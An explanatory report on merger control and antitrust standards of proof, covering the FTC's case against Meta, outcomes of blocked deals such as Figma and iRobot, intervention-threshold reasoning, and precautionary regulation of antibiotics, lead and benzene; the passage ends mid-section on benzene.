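The result depended heavily on the date for which the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist. The statute the FTC sued under covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and Boasberg took the present tense literally. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" this when it sues, but it needs "proper proof" to win a permanent order. It therefore had to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, regardless of its power in 2012 or 2020.

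By then people were using Facebook and Instagram differently. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends, which left Meta competing only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. But Boasberg found that Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They mostly watched short videos by strangers, chosen by an algorithm. TikTok had brought this format to the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it in 2020 with a feature called Reels. In a test on Instagram, users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than users without it.

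The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) also summarises the evidence Boasberg had about which apps people switched to. When Facebook and Instagram went down for part of a day in 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of Snapchat. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram gained the largest shares of the time people had spent on it. One of Meta's experts paid people to use Meta's apps less, and many turned to YouTube and TikTok.

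Boasberg concluded that all these apps compete in one market. The public version of his ruling omits Meta's share of that market, but Sullivan & Cromwell infer from the surrounding discussion that the share is below 33%. Courts usually require a share of at least 60% before they infer a monopoly.

In Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues' *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), six economists who support the FTC's appeal say that this reasoning contains a well-known error called the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about packaging. A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away too many customers. Anyone who tests the market at that point will see customers ready to leave and may wrongly conclude that the company always had close competitors. Meta's apps are free, so the equivalent of a price rise is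 more advertising or a worse product. If Meta had already gone as far in either direction as it profitably could, users' willingness to switch to TikTok would not prove that it lacked power.

The economists are right that evidence of switching can mislead in this way. But the FTC still needed some evidence that Meta's apps were worse than they would have been with more competition. It pointed to the growing number of advertisements, but Boasberg found that the advertisements had become more relevant and the apps had gained features. A second group of economists, supporting Meta, argued that the FTC cannot dismiss the evidence of switching without showing above-market prices, according to MLex's *Economists back Meta on appeal against US FTC monopolization claims* (2026).

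TikTok's success shows that buying Instagram did not protect Facebook from every later rival. It does not prove that the FTC was right to leave the purchases alone, because an independent Instagram might have forced Facebook to show fewer advertisements or protect privacy better during the six years between that purchase and TikTok's American launch. Boasberg did not believe that users would prefer the apps of ten years earlier, but he accepted that today's apps might still be worse than they would be with more competition. He called direct proof of this "elusive" because it requires a comparison with an "unknown counterfactual".

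### Does judging the present reward delay?

In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas ... as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2026), twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia objected to Boasberg's choice of date. They argue that if a company can escape liability by showing that its market has changed since the complaint, it has a reason to drag out the case. The company also controls most of the evidence, so it could time its disclosures for a moment when its market position looks weak. The states want judges to use the facts at the time of the complaint to decide whether a company broke the law, and then the facts at the end of the case to choose a remedy.

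Suppose a monopoly has a 15% chance of disappearing in any year, and a case takes five years. A monopoly that existed when the agency sued then has a 0.85⁵, or 44%, chance of still existing at judgment. Under Boasberg's rule, the agency would lose more than half of these cases even with perfect evidence on the day it sued. Under the states' rule, it could win them all, but in 56% of them a break-up would target a monopoly that no longer existed.

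The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that defends Boasberg's reading, starts from this second problem. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no deal would ever be final if a court could break up a company over conditions that had passed. It adds that a monopoly lost during a trial is "competition at work", and that the FTC can ask for a temporary order if it fears delay. Such an order could stop Meta from merging its apps more closely but could not stop the market from changing, so it only partly answers the states. The Chamber's argument from the law's wording is stronger. Another part of the same law covers a company that "has been or is using" unfair methods, but only in proceedings before the FTC itself. In 2021 the FTC asked Congress to add similar words to the provision it used against Meta, and Congress did not.

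Meta did not cause most of the delay in this case. The FTC waited eight years after the Instagram purchase to sue, and Boasberg dismissed its first complaint because the agency had barely tried to show that Meta was a monopolist.

The FTC could also have sued under merger law, which does not require proof of a monopoly. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the FTC may have preferred monopoly law because the 2001 Microsoft ruling requires less proof of what a lost young rival would have become. The FTC then failed to prove the monopoly.

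AFP's *US regulator appeals Meta's court victory in monopoly case* (2026) reported that the FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC filed its opening brief in May, Meta replied in August, and the FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case in early October. In late August the court had not set a hearing date.

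The FTC's best chance on appeal is probably its argument about dates, because that is a question of law and appeal judges largely defer to the trial judge on the facts. Boasberg himself wrote that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2020. Even if the FTC wins on this point, a court would still have to decide whether the purchases were unlawful and whether a break-up would now do any good.

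### What became of the companies

The FTC's experience with Meta is one kind of test. Other tests come from companies that stayed independent after an authority objected to a merger, a company that an authority forced its buyer to sell, and a company that a court let its buyer keep.

| Deal | Forecast of harm | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook with Instagram and WhatsApp | The FTC made none at the time; in 2020 it argued that both had threatened Facebook | Allowed in 2012 and 2014; the FTC lost its later case in 2025 | Meta kept both, and TikTok became a major rival |
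| Visa and Plaid | Plaid would let shoppers pay straight from bank accounts and take debit business from Visa | The US Justice Department sued; the companies gave up in January 2021 | Plaid stayed independent and offered bank payments |
| Adobe and Figma | Figma would expand into Adobe's markets for illustration and image editing | Britain and the EU objected provisionally; the companies gave up in December 2023 | Figma launched illustration tools and listed its shares in 2025 |
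| Amazon and iRobot | Amazon would make rival robot vacuums harder to find in its online shop | The EU objected provisionally; the companies gave up in January 2024 | iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 |
| Meta and Giphy | Britain would lose a possible challenger in display advertising, and other apps might lose access to GIFs | The CMA ordered a sale | Shutterstock bought Giphy in 2023 |
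| Meta and Within | Meta would otherwise have built its own virtual-reality fitness app | A US court refused to stop the deal in January 2023 | Meta stopped adding workouts to Within's app in January 2026 |
| Edwards and JenaValve | Edwards would control two competing heart implants | A US court blocked the deal in January 2026 | JenaValve's implant won US approval in March 2026 |

JenaValve succeeded soonest, winning approval for its implant, Trilogy, ten weeks after a judge blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying the company. Trilogy treats a leaking aortic valve without open-heart surgery. Edwards had already bought the developer of a competing implant, the J-Valve, in 2024. The judge had considered Trilogy unlikely to fail.

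Trilogy's approval was fairly easy to predict. According to Fierce Biotech's *JenaValve's Trilogy valve secures FDA's 1st approval in aortic regurgitation*, the device had been on the European market since 2021, and its American trial had enrolled 700 patients and met its goals. It was harder to predict that the J-Valve would also reach the market and that two owners would serve patients better than one. Trilogy was the first device of its kind to win American approval for aortic regurgitation, so there was not yet any competition to observe. Edwards might have won approval for Trilogy just as quickly.

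Visa had agreed to pay $5.3 billion for Plaid, which connects financial apps to people's bank accounts. Investors valued Plaid at $13.4 billion three months after the deal collapsed, and at $6.1 billion in April 2025, 15% above Visa's price. Valuations of financial technology companies rose and fell together in those years, so neither figure measures how much pressure Plaid puts on Visa, and the higher one doesn't confirm that Visa was trying to buy a serious threat cheaply.

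Plaid did launch tools for paying directly from a bank account, as the Justice Department had predicted. But when the department sued Visa in 2024 for monopolising debit payments, it alleged that Visa still handled more than 60% of American debit transactions. Plaid had entered the market without yet changing it much. The department may have been right about Plaid's entry but wrong about its effects, or the effects may need more time to appear.

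Figma makes software for designing websites and apps, and Adobe had offered $20 billion for it. Figma sold shares to the public in July 2025 at a price that valued it at about $19 billion. The shares more than tripled on their first day, but by early 2026 they had fallen below the offering price. As with Plaid, whether the buyer's offer looks low or high depends on the date chosen for comparison.

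Figma's products support the authorities' forecast more directly. In May 2025 Figma announced tools for illustration and marketing images, which brought it closer to Adobe's main business. However, Adobe had paid Figma a $1 billion fee when the deal collapsed, which Figma would not have received if Adobe had never made an offer. The authorities had also worried about losing competition from Adobe's own design program, Adobe XD, but Adobe did not revive it after the deal failed.

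Critics of merger control often cite iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On the day Amazon withdrew from buying the company, iRobot announced it would cut about 31% of its staff. Less than two years later it filed for bankruptcy, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over. Amazon's money would probably have prevented the collapse, at least for a time, so the case is good evidence that stopping a deal can do harm.

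iRobot's sales fell from about $1.6 billion in 2021 to $0.9 billion in 2023, before Amazon's deal to buy it collapsed. This decline casts doubt on any assumption that customers would have had a healthy independent iRobot without the merger. It is weaker evidence that the European Commission's forecast was wrong, because the Commission feared that Amazon would favour Roombas over other vacuum cleaners in its shop, and Amazon never had the chance to do so.

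Shutterstock, an image library, paid $53 million for Giphy, about a sixth of what Meta had paid three years earlier. It told investors to expect very little revenue from Giphy in 2023. The low price and revenue forecast fit both Meta's argument that Giphy had never been much of a threat in advertising and the CMA's view that Meta had damaged Giphy by closing its advertising service. The forced sale may also have lowered the price, since buyers rarely pay full price when they know that the owner has to sell. The sale achieved the CMA's other aim of putting the GIF library in the hands of a company with no social network to favour.

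Meta stopped producing new workouts for Supernatural, Within's fitness app for virtual-reality headsets, while cutting jobs across its virtual-reality division. Subscribers could keep using the old workouts. The FTC had not predicted this apparent harm, which the court failed to prevent. It had objected that Meta would buy an app when it could have built a second one. Meta never released its own fitness app, and we can't tell whether it would have done so without the purchase, or whether an independent Within would have survived weak demand for headsets. Bottan and Gautier's test for suspicious closures would also have missed the case, because the change came too long after the purchase.

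### Why a few cases cannot settle the matter

Supporters of strict merger control can cite Figma and critics iRobot, but both examples come from an unusual group. Authorities object to few deals, and these tend to involve targets with good products and strong prospects. We should expect many of these targets to do well as independent companies, so their success does not mean that a typical start-up would. The sample also leaves out deals that companies never proposed because they expected an objection.

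The review changes the companies too. Figma and iRobot each spent a year or more waiting to be acquired, and then lost the buyer. Figma received a fee of $1 billion. iRobot received $94 million, after borrowing $200 million during the review to keep operating. Neither company's later history is therefore quite the counterfactual that the authority was trying to predict.

Even if we could mark each of the seven forecasts right or wrong, seven would be too few to judge how accurate such forecasts are. Someone tossing a coin would have a 23% chance of getting at least five right, and someone who was right 80% of the time would have a 15% chance of getting fewer than five.

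A good decision can also have a bad outcome. If an authority blocks only deals with a 70% chance of causing harm, and its estimates are accurate, about three in ten of the blocked deals would have been harmless. To check the estimates, we would need many forecasts with stated probabilities, so we could see whether harms rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Authorities seldom state probabilities, and we never see whether a blocked deal would have caused harm.

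### What larger studies have found

Economists have a better method for mergers that went ahead. They compare the change in the merged companies' prices with the change in the prices of similar products that the merger did not affect. If the merged companies' prices rise by 6% and the other prices rise by 4%, they attribute the two-percentage-point difference to the merger.

Which mergers a study examines matters as much as its method. Most mergers are harmless, so finding that the average merger barely changes prices would not tell us whether authorities are too lenient. Ashenfelter and Hosken (2010), in *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, chose five American mergers of consumer goods companies that the authorities had allowed but might well have challenged. Prices rose after four of them, typically by 3% to 7%. This suggests that the authorities were allowing some harmful borderline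 mergers, though five is a small sample.

Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) combined the results of many such studies. Most of the mergers had raised prices, and Kwoka concluded that American enforcement had been too weak. Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, replied that the sample was too small and unrepresentative to support that conclusion. Researchers tend to study mergers that looked suspicious, in industries where price data are easy to obtain.

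Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) reduced this problem in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* by studying a comprehensive set of mergers in American packaged consumer goods. Prices rose by about 1.5% on average, with large differences between deals. They also estimated that the agencies tend to challenge a merger when the agencies expect average prices to rise by more than about 8% to 9%.

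We can learn little from these studies about a purchase like Alder's. Suppose Alder charges $5,000 for its pump both before and after buying Birch. A price study would find no effect. If competition from Birch's pump would have forced the price down to $4,000, patients have lost $1,000 each, but the data don't show this loss because Alder never charged the lower price.

Researchers can use share prices to study blocked mergers as well as completed ones. If investors expect a merger to raise prices across a market, shares in the merging companies' competitors should rise when the merger is announced, because those competitors can charge more too. Their shares should fall if investors expect the merged company to become more efficient. *The Political Economy of European Merger Control* (Duso, Neven and Röller, 2007) applied this test to 164 European Commission decisions and found apparent mistakes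 in both directions. But the test compares the Commission's forecast with investors' forecasts, not with what happened. It is also hard to apply to start-ups, since a competitor's shares might rise only because investors think it will receive the next offer.

The closest thing to a systematic check of merger decisions on digital start-ups is a review of individual case files, which the consultancy Lear carried out for the CMA in *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (2019). It covered Britain's clearance of Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze in 2013. The British authority had found no evidence that Instagram was especially well placed to compete with Facebook for advertising in the short run. Lear concluded that the two clearances might have missed opportunities for a challenger to emerge, but that the purchases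 might also have helped both apps improve.

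## Should a small chance of a large harm be enough?

The British officials who cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of Waze had evidence that both start-ups were growing quickly. According to Lear's review, as quoted by the OECD, they dismissed it mostly because they could not be sure the growth would lead to anything. Lear added that authorities will "rarely, if ever" find conclusive evidence of future growth. If so, an authority that acts only on probable harm will allow most purchases of young rivals, including a few that turn out to be very harmful. Some economists and lawyers therefore want authorities to consider the size of a possible harm as well as its probability.

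### The intervention threshold

Suppose that buying Birch would certainly let Alder make pumps more cheaply, which would save patients $20 million. If Birch stays independent, it has a 30% chance of becoming a serious rival and saving patients $100 million, and a 70% chance of failing and saving them nothing. The deal would probably help patients, but on average they would save $30 million without it and $20 million with it. An authority that asks whether harm is more likely than not would clear the deal, and one that compares average results would block it.

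To state the rule in general, let p be the probability that a deal is harmful, H the loss if the authority allows a harmful deal, and B the loss if it blocks a harmless one. Allowing the deal has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

The fraction on the right is the intervention threshold, the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. In the example, B is $20 million. H is $80 million, because patients lose $100 million in savings from competition but still get the $20 million from cheaper manufacturing. The threshold is therefore 20%, and the 30% chance of harm exceeds it.

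The threshold is one half only when H equals B. Anyone who applies "more likely than not" to every merger in effect assumes that wrongful clearances and wrongful prohibitions do equal harm. If a wrongful clearance does twice as much harm as a wrongful prohibition, the threshold falls to 33%. If the reverse is true, it rises to 67%.

In its 2020 paper, the OECD mentioned a 25% to 30% prospect of harm, which it credits to the economist Amelia Fletcher. Fletcher proposed this as the point at which the companies would have to prove that the deal's benefits outweigh its harms. The authority would block the deal at that probability only if they could not. If the figure were used as the threshold for intervention itself, 25% would imply that H is three times B, and 30% that H is about 2.3 times B.

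Some critics respond that unlikely events need stronger proof. A report of a lion in a London park needs more support than a report of a dog. The OECD answers that airports ask passengers not to leave suitcases unattended even though a forgotten suitcase is probably harmless. We can accept both points, because it takes more evidence to believe in the lion, but a lion is dangerous enough to justify closing the park even if we are less sure it is there. Checking a suitcase causes little disruption, though, so it is more like opening an investigation than blocking a merger.

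The OECD also warns against comparing a merger only with the most likely alternative. In one of its examples, a start-up has a 40% chance of failing without the merger, a 30% chance of becoming powerful under another buyer, and a 30% chance of remaining small under another buyer. Failure is the most likely outcome, but the product has a 60% chance of surviving. An authority that assumes failure will find no harm and will repeat the mistake in every similar case. The OECD would prefer authorities to estimate the merger's effect in each possible future and weight the results by probability.

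### The balance of harms

The best-known proposal to put this reasoning into law came from the Digital Competition Expert Panel, which the economist Jason Furman chaired for the British government. Its report, *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), recommended a "balance of harms" test, under which the CMA would consider the scale of a possible harm as well as its likelihood. The panel thought that in cases about potential competition and innovation, the test "would only broaden the set of mergers which may be found problematic".

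*The balance of probabilities vs. the balance of harms in merger control* (Spiegel, 2025) shows that a balance of harms can lead to either more or fewer prohibitions than a "more likely than not" standard. If a merger's possible effects on customers are ranked from worst to best, an authority using "more likely than not" blocks the merger when the middle (median) effect is harmful. Under a balance of harms, it blocks the merger when the average effect is harmful. A few disastrous possibilities lower the average and lead to more prohibitions, while a few excellent ones raise it and lead to fewer.

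Suppose a deal has a 60% chance of costing patients $10 million and a 40% chance of producing a much better pump, worth $50 million to them. Harm is more likely than not, so the authority would block the deal today. But patients gain $14 million on average, so the authority would allow it under a balance of harms. Either side could therefore use the test to rely on an unlikely but very large effect, whether a benefit that favors the merger or a harm that counts against it.

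In Spiegel's two worked examples, the balance of harms test is stricter when the authority is unsure how strong the target would have become, and more lenient when it is unsure how much the merger will cut costs. The difference is very small in both examples. In one, the tests give different results only if the cost saving is between 5.214 and 5.223 units. The choice of test matters much more when some possible outcomes are extreme, as supporters of the balance of harms test believe they are for start-ups.

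Spiegel also reports an estimate by Cabral (2023) that moving to a balance-of-harms test would raise welfare by 15%. The figure comes from a model of start-ups, buyers and merger reviews, not from any country's experience with the test, so its accuracy depends on how realistic the model is.

### Why Britain kept its test

Eight days after the government published the panel's report, the CMA's chief executive raised doubts about the test in a letter, *Digital Competition Expert Panel recommendations* (Coscelli, 2019). Coscelli supported effective merger control in digital markets but saw "practical challenges" in applying the test transparently and robustly (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *CMA challenges call for new UK merger laws*). Coscelli also warned of "a fundamental shift in merger policy". According to the OECD, the CMA feared it might have to intervene much more often in traditional industries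 as well.

A government taskforce then suggested a simpler change, which would let the CMA block a deal in phase 2 investigations if there was a "realistic prospect" of harm, the test it already used in phase 1. This would apply only to companies with "strategic market status", a new legal category for a small number of powerful digital firms. In 2021 the UK government said it was inclined to agree, and used Instagram as its example. When Facebook bought it, Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, but people spent about as much time on it as on Twitter. The government thought Instagram had a realistic chance of growing into a competitor to Facebook, but that the chance was probably below 50%.

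The taskforce's proposal would have been easier to apply than a balance of harms because officials would not have had to put a value on H. But it would have lowered the required probability for every deal by these companies, whether the possible loss was barely substantial or enormous. It would also have removed much of the reason for having two phases. The CMA sends a deal to phase 2 because it sees a realistic prospect of harm, so under the proposal it could have blocked the deal without learning more.

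The UK government dropped the lower threshold in 2022. Its *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets* describes the threshold as a "significant change" for which there was not enough evidence, and mentions possible effects on innovation and investment. The largest technology companies and law firms had strongly opposed the change. Most other technology companies and academics had supported it, though some of them preferred a balance of harms.

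The concern about investment amounts to a claim that B is large, since B should include start-ups that people don't found because they would be harder to sell. The government did not estimate B or H. It kept a separate plan to make the designated companies report their most significant purchases in advance, which would give the CMA more information without changing what it had to prove.

### Reversing the burden of proof

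Other reformers would make the companies supply the evidence. American courts already do this under the structural presumption, which treats a merger as harmful when market shares and concentration are high enough, unless the companies show otherwise. The rule would not help against Alder's purchase of Birch, because Birch has no market share to add.

Motta and Peitz (2020), in *Removal of Potential Competitors*, would reverse the burden of proof at least when one of the merging companies is "systemic", meaning among the most powerful. In their example, Google buys a start-up with a promising search technology. The purchase might slightly improve Google's search engine, but without it the start-up might have grown into a challenger, which they call "a low probability event, but one with a huge benefit". They also argue that the buyer often knows more than the authority. Facebook, for example,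 tracked WhatsApp's growth for months before buying WhatsApp, using data from Onavo, an app Facebook owned.

The law professors Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu made a similar case in 2020. This account of their views relies on quotations in *Shifting the Burden in Acquisitions of Nascent and Potential Competitors*, by a critic, Ezrielev. Hemphill and Wu favour "a bias to action" against purchases of nascent competitors, because established companies have the means and the motive to destroy or absorb firms that threaten them. The signs of danger they cite include early direct competition, a target in a neighbouring market, a buyer that repeatedly acquires young rivals, and a price well above other offers. They call their approach "very far from a general ban", since it would at most discourage purchases by the firm or firms that the start-up threatens most.

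Reversing the burden of proof changes the result when the evidence is inadequate, while lowering the threshold changes it when good evidence shows that harm is possible but unlikely. Suppose the law still required harm to be more likely than not, but Alder had to prove that it wasn't. If good evidence put the chance of harm at 30%, Alder could present that evidence and win. If the evidence were too thin to support any estimate, Alder would lose.

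Fletcher's proposal combines the two. The OECD reports that in 2020 twelve American scholars suggested to Congress that a challenger might win by showing that a merger "increases the risk of competitive harm". Read literally, this test would require almost no minimum probability of harm, because almost every purchase of a possible rival increases the risk a little.

### Is there enough evidence for a change?

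Ezrielev, a former economic adviser to a chairman of the FTC, objects that it is unclear which deals the proposals cover. The economist Carl Shapiro would let the government meet its initial burden by showing that the target is "reasonably likely" to become a rival in the foreseeable future. Ezrielev asks whether that means a 25% chance of entry within ten years or a 20% chance within five. One could use the formula to answer him, but only after assigning values to H and B.

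Ezrielev also doubts that companies could ever rebut the presumption. They would normally do so by casting doubt on the government's forecast, but the presumption already allows for a doubtful forecast. If the aim is to compare expected costs, a judge should let companies offer benefits that are just as speculative, and discount them by their probability, as with the harms. The International Center for Law & Economics praised the European Commission's draft guidelines for moving towards such equal treatment of harms and benefits.

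Ezrielev argues that reformers have not identified a single wrongly allowed purchase that did serious harm, as do Jacobson and Mufarrige (2020) in *Acquisitions of "Nascent" Competitors*. Jacobson and Mufarrige, lawyers whose firm represents Google, point to the growth of the acquired products. YouTube, for example, had 100 million video views a day when Google bought it and now has more than five billion. This growth doesn't settle whether competition suffered because, as the OECD notes, even a very successful division puts no competitive pressure on its parent company, whereas a smaller independent firm would.

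The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because proving that a purchase did harm requires knowing what the target would have done if it had not been bought, which Ezrielev accepts is difficult to establish. The lack of proven cases does not justify reform either, since it is just as hard to prove that a purchase was beneficial. The OECD adds that clearing a deal is also a decision, and that it makes sense only given some view of what the target would have become.

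Jacobson and Mufarrige oppose the reformers but share some of their reasoning. They would normally require a probability just above 50%, but would accept less if "the potential harm is so severe that it cannot be risked", and they give COVID-19 as an example. They also think it "makes good sense" to require a lower likelihood of competition when the buyer has more market power, an idea they take from Shapiro and two other economists. They disagree with the reformers mainly about how large the harm usually is when a technology company buys a start-up.

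### Do markets correct wrongful clearances?

The classic argument that B is larger than H comes from *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), by the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook. Easterbrook argued that high prices attract new competitors, so the market eventually corrects a wrongful clearance. A wrongful prohibition may last much longer, because courts follow their earlier rulings and other companies give up similar plans. Manne and colleagues build on this argument to oppose stricter merger rules.

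The argument depends on how long each kind of mistake lasts. Suppose either mistake costs customers $10 million a year. If new competitors end the harm from a wrongful clearance after three years, but a wrongful prohibition deprives customers of lower costs for ten years, then H is $30 million, B is $100 million and the threshold is 77%. If the harm from the clearance lasts ten years, but the loss from the prohibition ends after three years because another company buys the blocked target, the threshold is 23%.

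The OECD gives several reasons to expect markets to correct themselves slowly. High prices today may not attract a newcomer, because its profit depends on prices after it enters, and the established company may have cut them by then. Where entry requires a large investment that a company cannot recover, two firms that merge in order to raise prices probably do not expect a new rival to undo the increase. A company that has bought one start-up may also be able to buy the next.

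A review by the consultancy KPMG also gives reason for caution. In four of the eight British cases it examined, the authority had cleared a merger partly because it expected competitors to enter or expand, and this did not happen as predicted.

TikTok challenged Facebook, as Easterbrook would predict, but only years after the Instagram purchase. The harm from wrongly blocking a merger can also last, because another buyer may never appear. Easterbrook's argument is therefore strongest in markets that newcomers can enter cheaply, and weakest where customers stay with a service because everyone else uses it.

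These replies do not answer the point about deterrence. Ezrielev reports that in 2019 American companies backed by venture capital had 836 exits through mergers and acquisitions and 82 through stock market listings. Hemphill and Wu would let start-ups sell to any buyer they did not seriously threaten, but Ezrielev replies that losing even one bidder can lower the price. The loss could be large for Birch, since Alder can afford to outbid everyone else. We can't tell from the 836 sales how often the highest bidder is also the most threatened company.

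### What if nobody knows how large the harm would be?

To estimate H for the Alder deal, an official would have to guess how far Birch's pump would have lowered prices, for how many patients, and for how many years. Two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

| Cost of a wrongful clearance (H) compared with a wrongful prohibition (B) | Intervention threshold | Threshold if H is really ten times larger |
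|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | 50% |
| Three tenths | 77% | 25% |
| Equal | 50% | 9% |
| Three times | 25% | 3% |
| Ten times | 9% | 1% |

Suppose B is $100 million and H is equally likely to be $100 million or $1 billion. The authority should use the average H, $550 million, which gives a threshold of 15%. Now suppose somebody persuades it that there is also a 1% chance that H is $50 billion. The average rises to about $1.04 billion and the threshold falls to 9%. A possibility supported by almost no evidence has cut the threshold by more than 40%. Companies could exaggerate B in the same way by claiming that a prohibition would deter billions of dollars of investment.

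But an authority that keeps the present test is still comparing H with B, because using a threshold of one half for every deal means treating them as equal. The authority may also be able to decide without an exact figure. Blocking a deal with probability p of harm is worthwhile if H is more than (1 − p)/p times B. If H is between one and ten times B, blocking a deal with a 60% chance of harm is worthwhile, since the ratio of H to B has to exceed only 0.67. Blocking a deal with a 5% chance is not, since the ratio would have to exceed 19. At 20% it would have to exceed 4, so the authority would need to narrow its estimate of H before deciding.

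The OECD suggests that authorities publish the probability they assign to each possible future, so that companies can challenge it and researchers can check it later. It prefers this to keeping the present test while officials quietly exaggerate the chance that a start-up would have succeeded. Publication would do less to keep estimates of H accurate, because nobody observes the full harm from losing a competitor.

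### Can companies predict the result?

A company deciding whether to make an offer can ask its lawyers whether harm is probable, but it would be harder to guess what value an official might put on an unlikely harm. The OECD replies that companies already struggle to predict decisions about start-ups. That is a fair answer for a deal like Alder's, but not for a merger of two supermarket chains, where market shares and past prices give companies a reasonable idea of what to expect.

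One solution is to fix the conditions for action in advance. Jacobson and Mufarrige would have authorities consider action only if the target was likely to win at least 10% of the dominant company's market, normally within two or three years. This rule is fairly predictable, but it excludes slow or improbable challengers, however valuable.

Legislators could instead set a lower threshold for a defined group of buyers, as Britain considered doing. If they chose 25%, they would be openly deciding that H is three times B for these companies. Officials would not have to estimate H in each case, but the threshold would be too low for some deals and too high for others.

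EU legislators would probably have to amend the Merger Regulation before a small chance of a large harm could be enough to block a merger, because the Court of Justice requires the same standard of proof for blocking a merger as for clearing it.

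## How do safety and environmental laws handle harms that are only predicted?

EU health law lets authorities act on harms that may be improbable. Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions can restrict a product while scientists are still unsure whether it is dangerous. The leading case concerns an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals.

### Banning an antibiotic before proof of harm

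For many years farmers added low doses of virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster on less food. Virginiamycin is a streptogramin, one of a family of antibiotics that doctors also use to treat people. Denmark stopped farmers from using it after a government laboratory warned that bacteria in animals could become resistant to the whole family and pass that resistance to humans. The laboratory accepted there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*).

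The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee said the study added nothing. In December the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

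The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), authorities need not wait until a risk's "reality and seriousness" are fully apparent, but they cannot act on "mere conjecture". Before acting, they must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. Officials with political responsibility then decide how much risk is acceptable, though they cannot require zero risk.

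The court let the Council overrule its own scientific committee because deciding what risk society should accept is a political question. But the Council had to give reasons for disagreeing that were of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's. The court also gave weight to how long the harm would last. It called resistance "virtually irreversible", so if the Council waited for proof, a ban might come too late to keep the drugs effective.

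The judgment sets no minimum probability of harm. Suppose a ban would cost farmers €50 million and losing a family of human medicines would cost €5 billion. The intervention threshold would be about 1%, and the court's test would allow the Council to act on a risk that small if scientific evidence supported it. The test would also allow a ban if the two costs were much closer, because the Council did not have to state a threshold. Pfizer had complained that the institutions were pursuing zero risk for political reasons, and a court cannot easily rule that out if the institutions have not stated how much risk is too much.

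In a companion case, the court went further and upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on that product. The court held that the Council could rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class.

### Lead in gasoline

Each American statute sets its own test for acting on a predicted harm. In the early 1970s the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a gasoline additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. Nobody disputed that lead was poisonous in large amounts or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and nobody could trace lead in the blood to its source. Researchers also had no unexposed population for comparison.

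Ethyl Corporation and other companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. A panel of judges struck the rule down and required the EPA to show with facts that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

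The majority held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough. It relied on a case about a mining company that had dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Another appeals court had found a danger there even though only an unproved medical theory linked swallowing the fibres to cancer. Because the risk was remote, that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop. A weaker case can therefore justify a milder order, and the EPA also took a milder approach by phasing lead down.

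The majority allowed the EPA to act without "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The agency could combine animal experiments, clinical studies and surveys of whole populations, even though none was conclusive alone. But combining evidence this way makes a weak step in the reasoning easier to overlook, as it does in an overall assessment of a merger.

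The companies also argued that lead from cars had to be dangerous by itself before it could be regulated. The court answered with an example in which air and food each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. Merger law has a similar difficulty when a dominant company buys start-ups one at a time and each purchase looks harmless.

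The Clean Air Act also took account of the burdens and risks of intervention. The EPA needed evidence of actual harm to set national air quality standards, which forced every state to act. Before banning a fuel additive, it had to find that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. An authority that ignored this counterfactual could make people worse off.

### Benzene at work

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about its effects below 10 parts per million. OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless proven otherwise, so it set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet.

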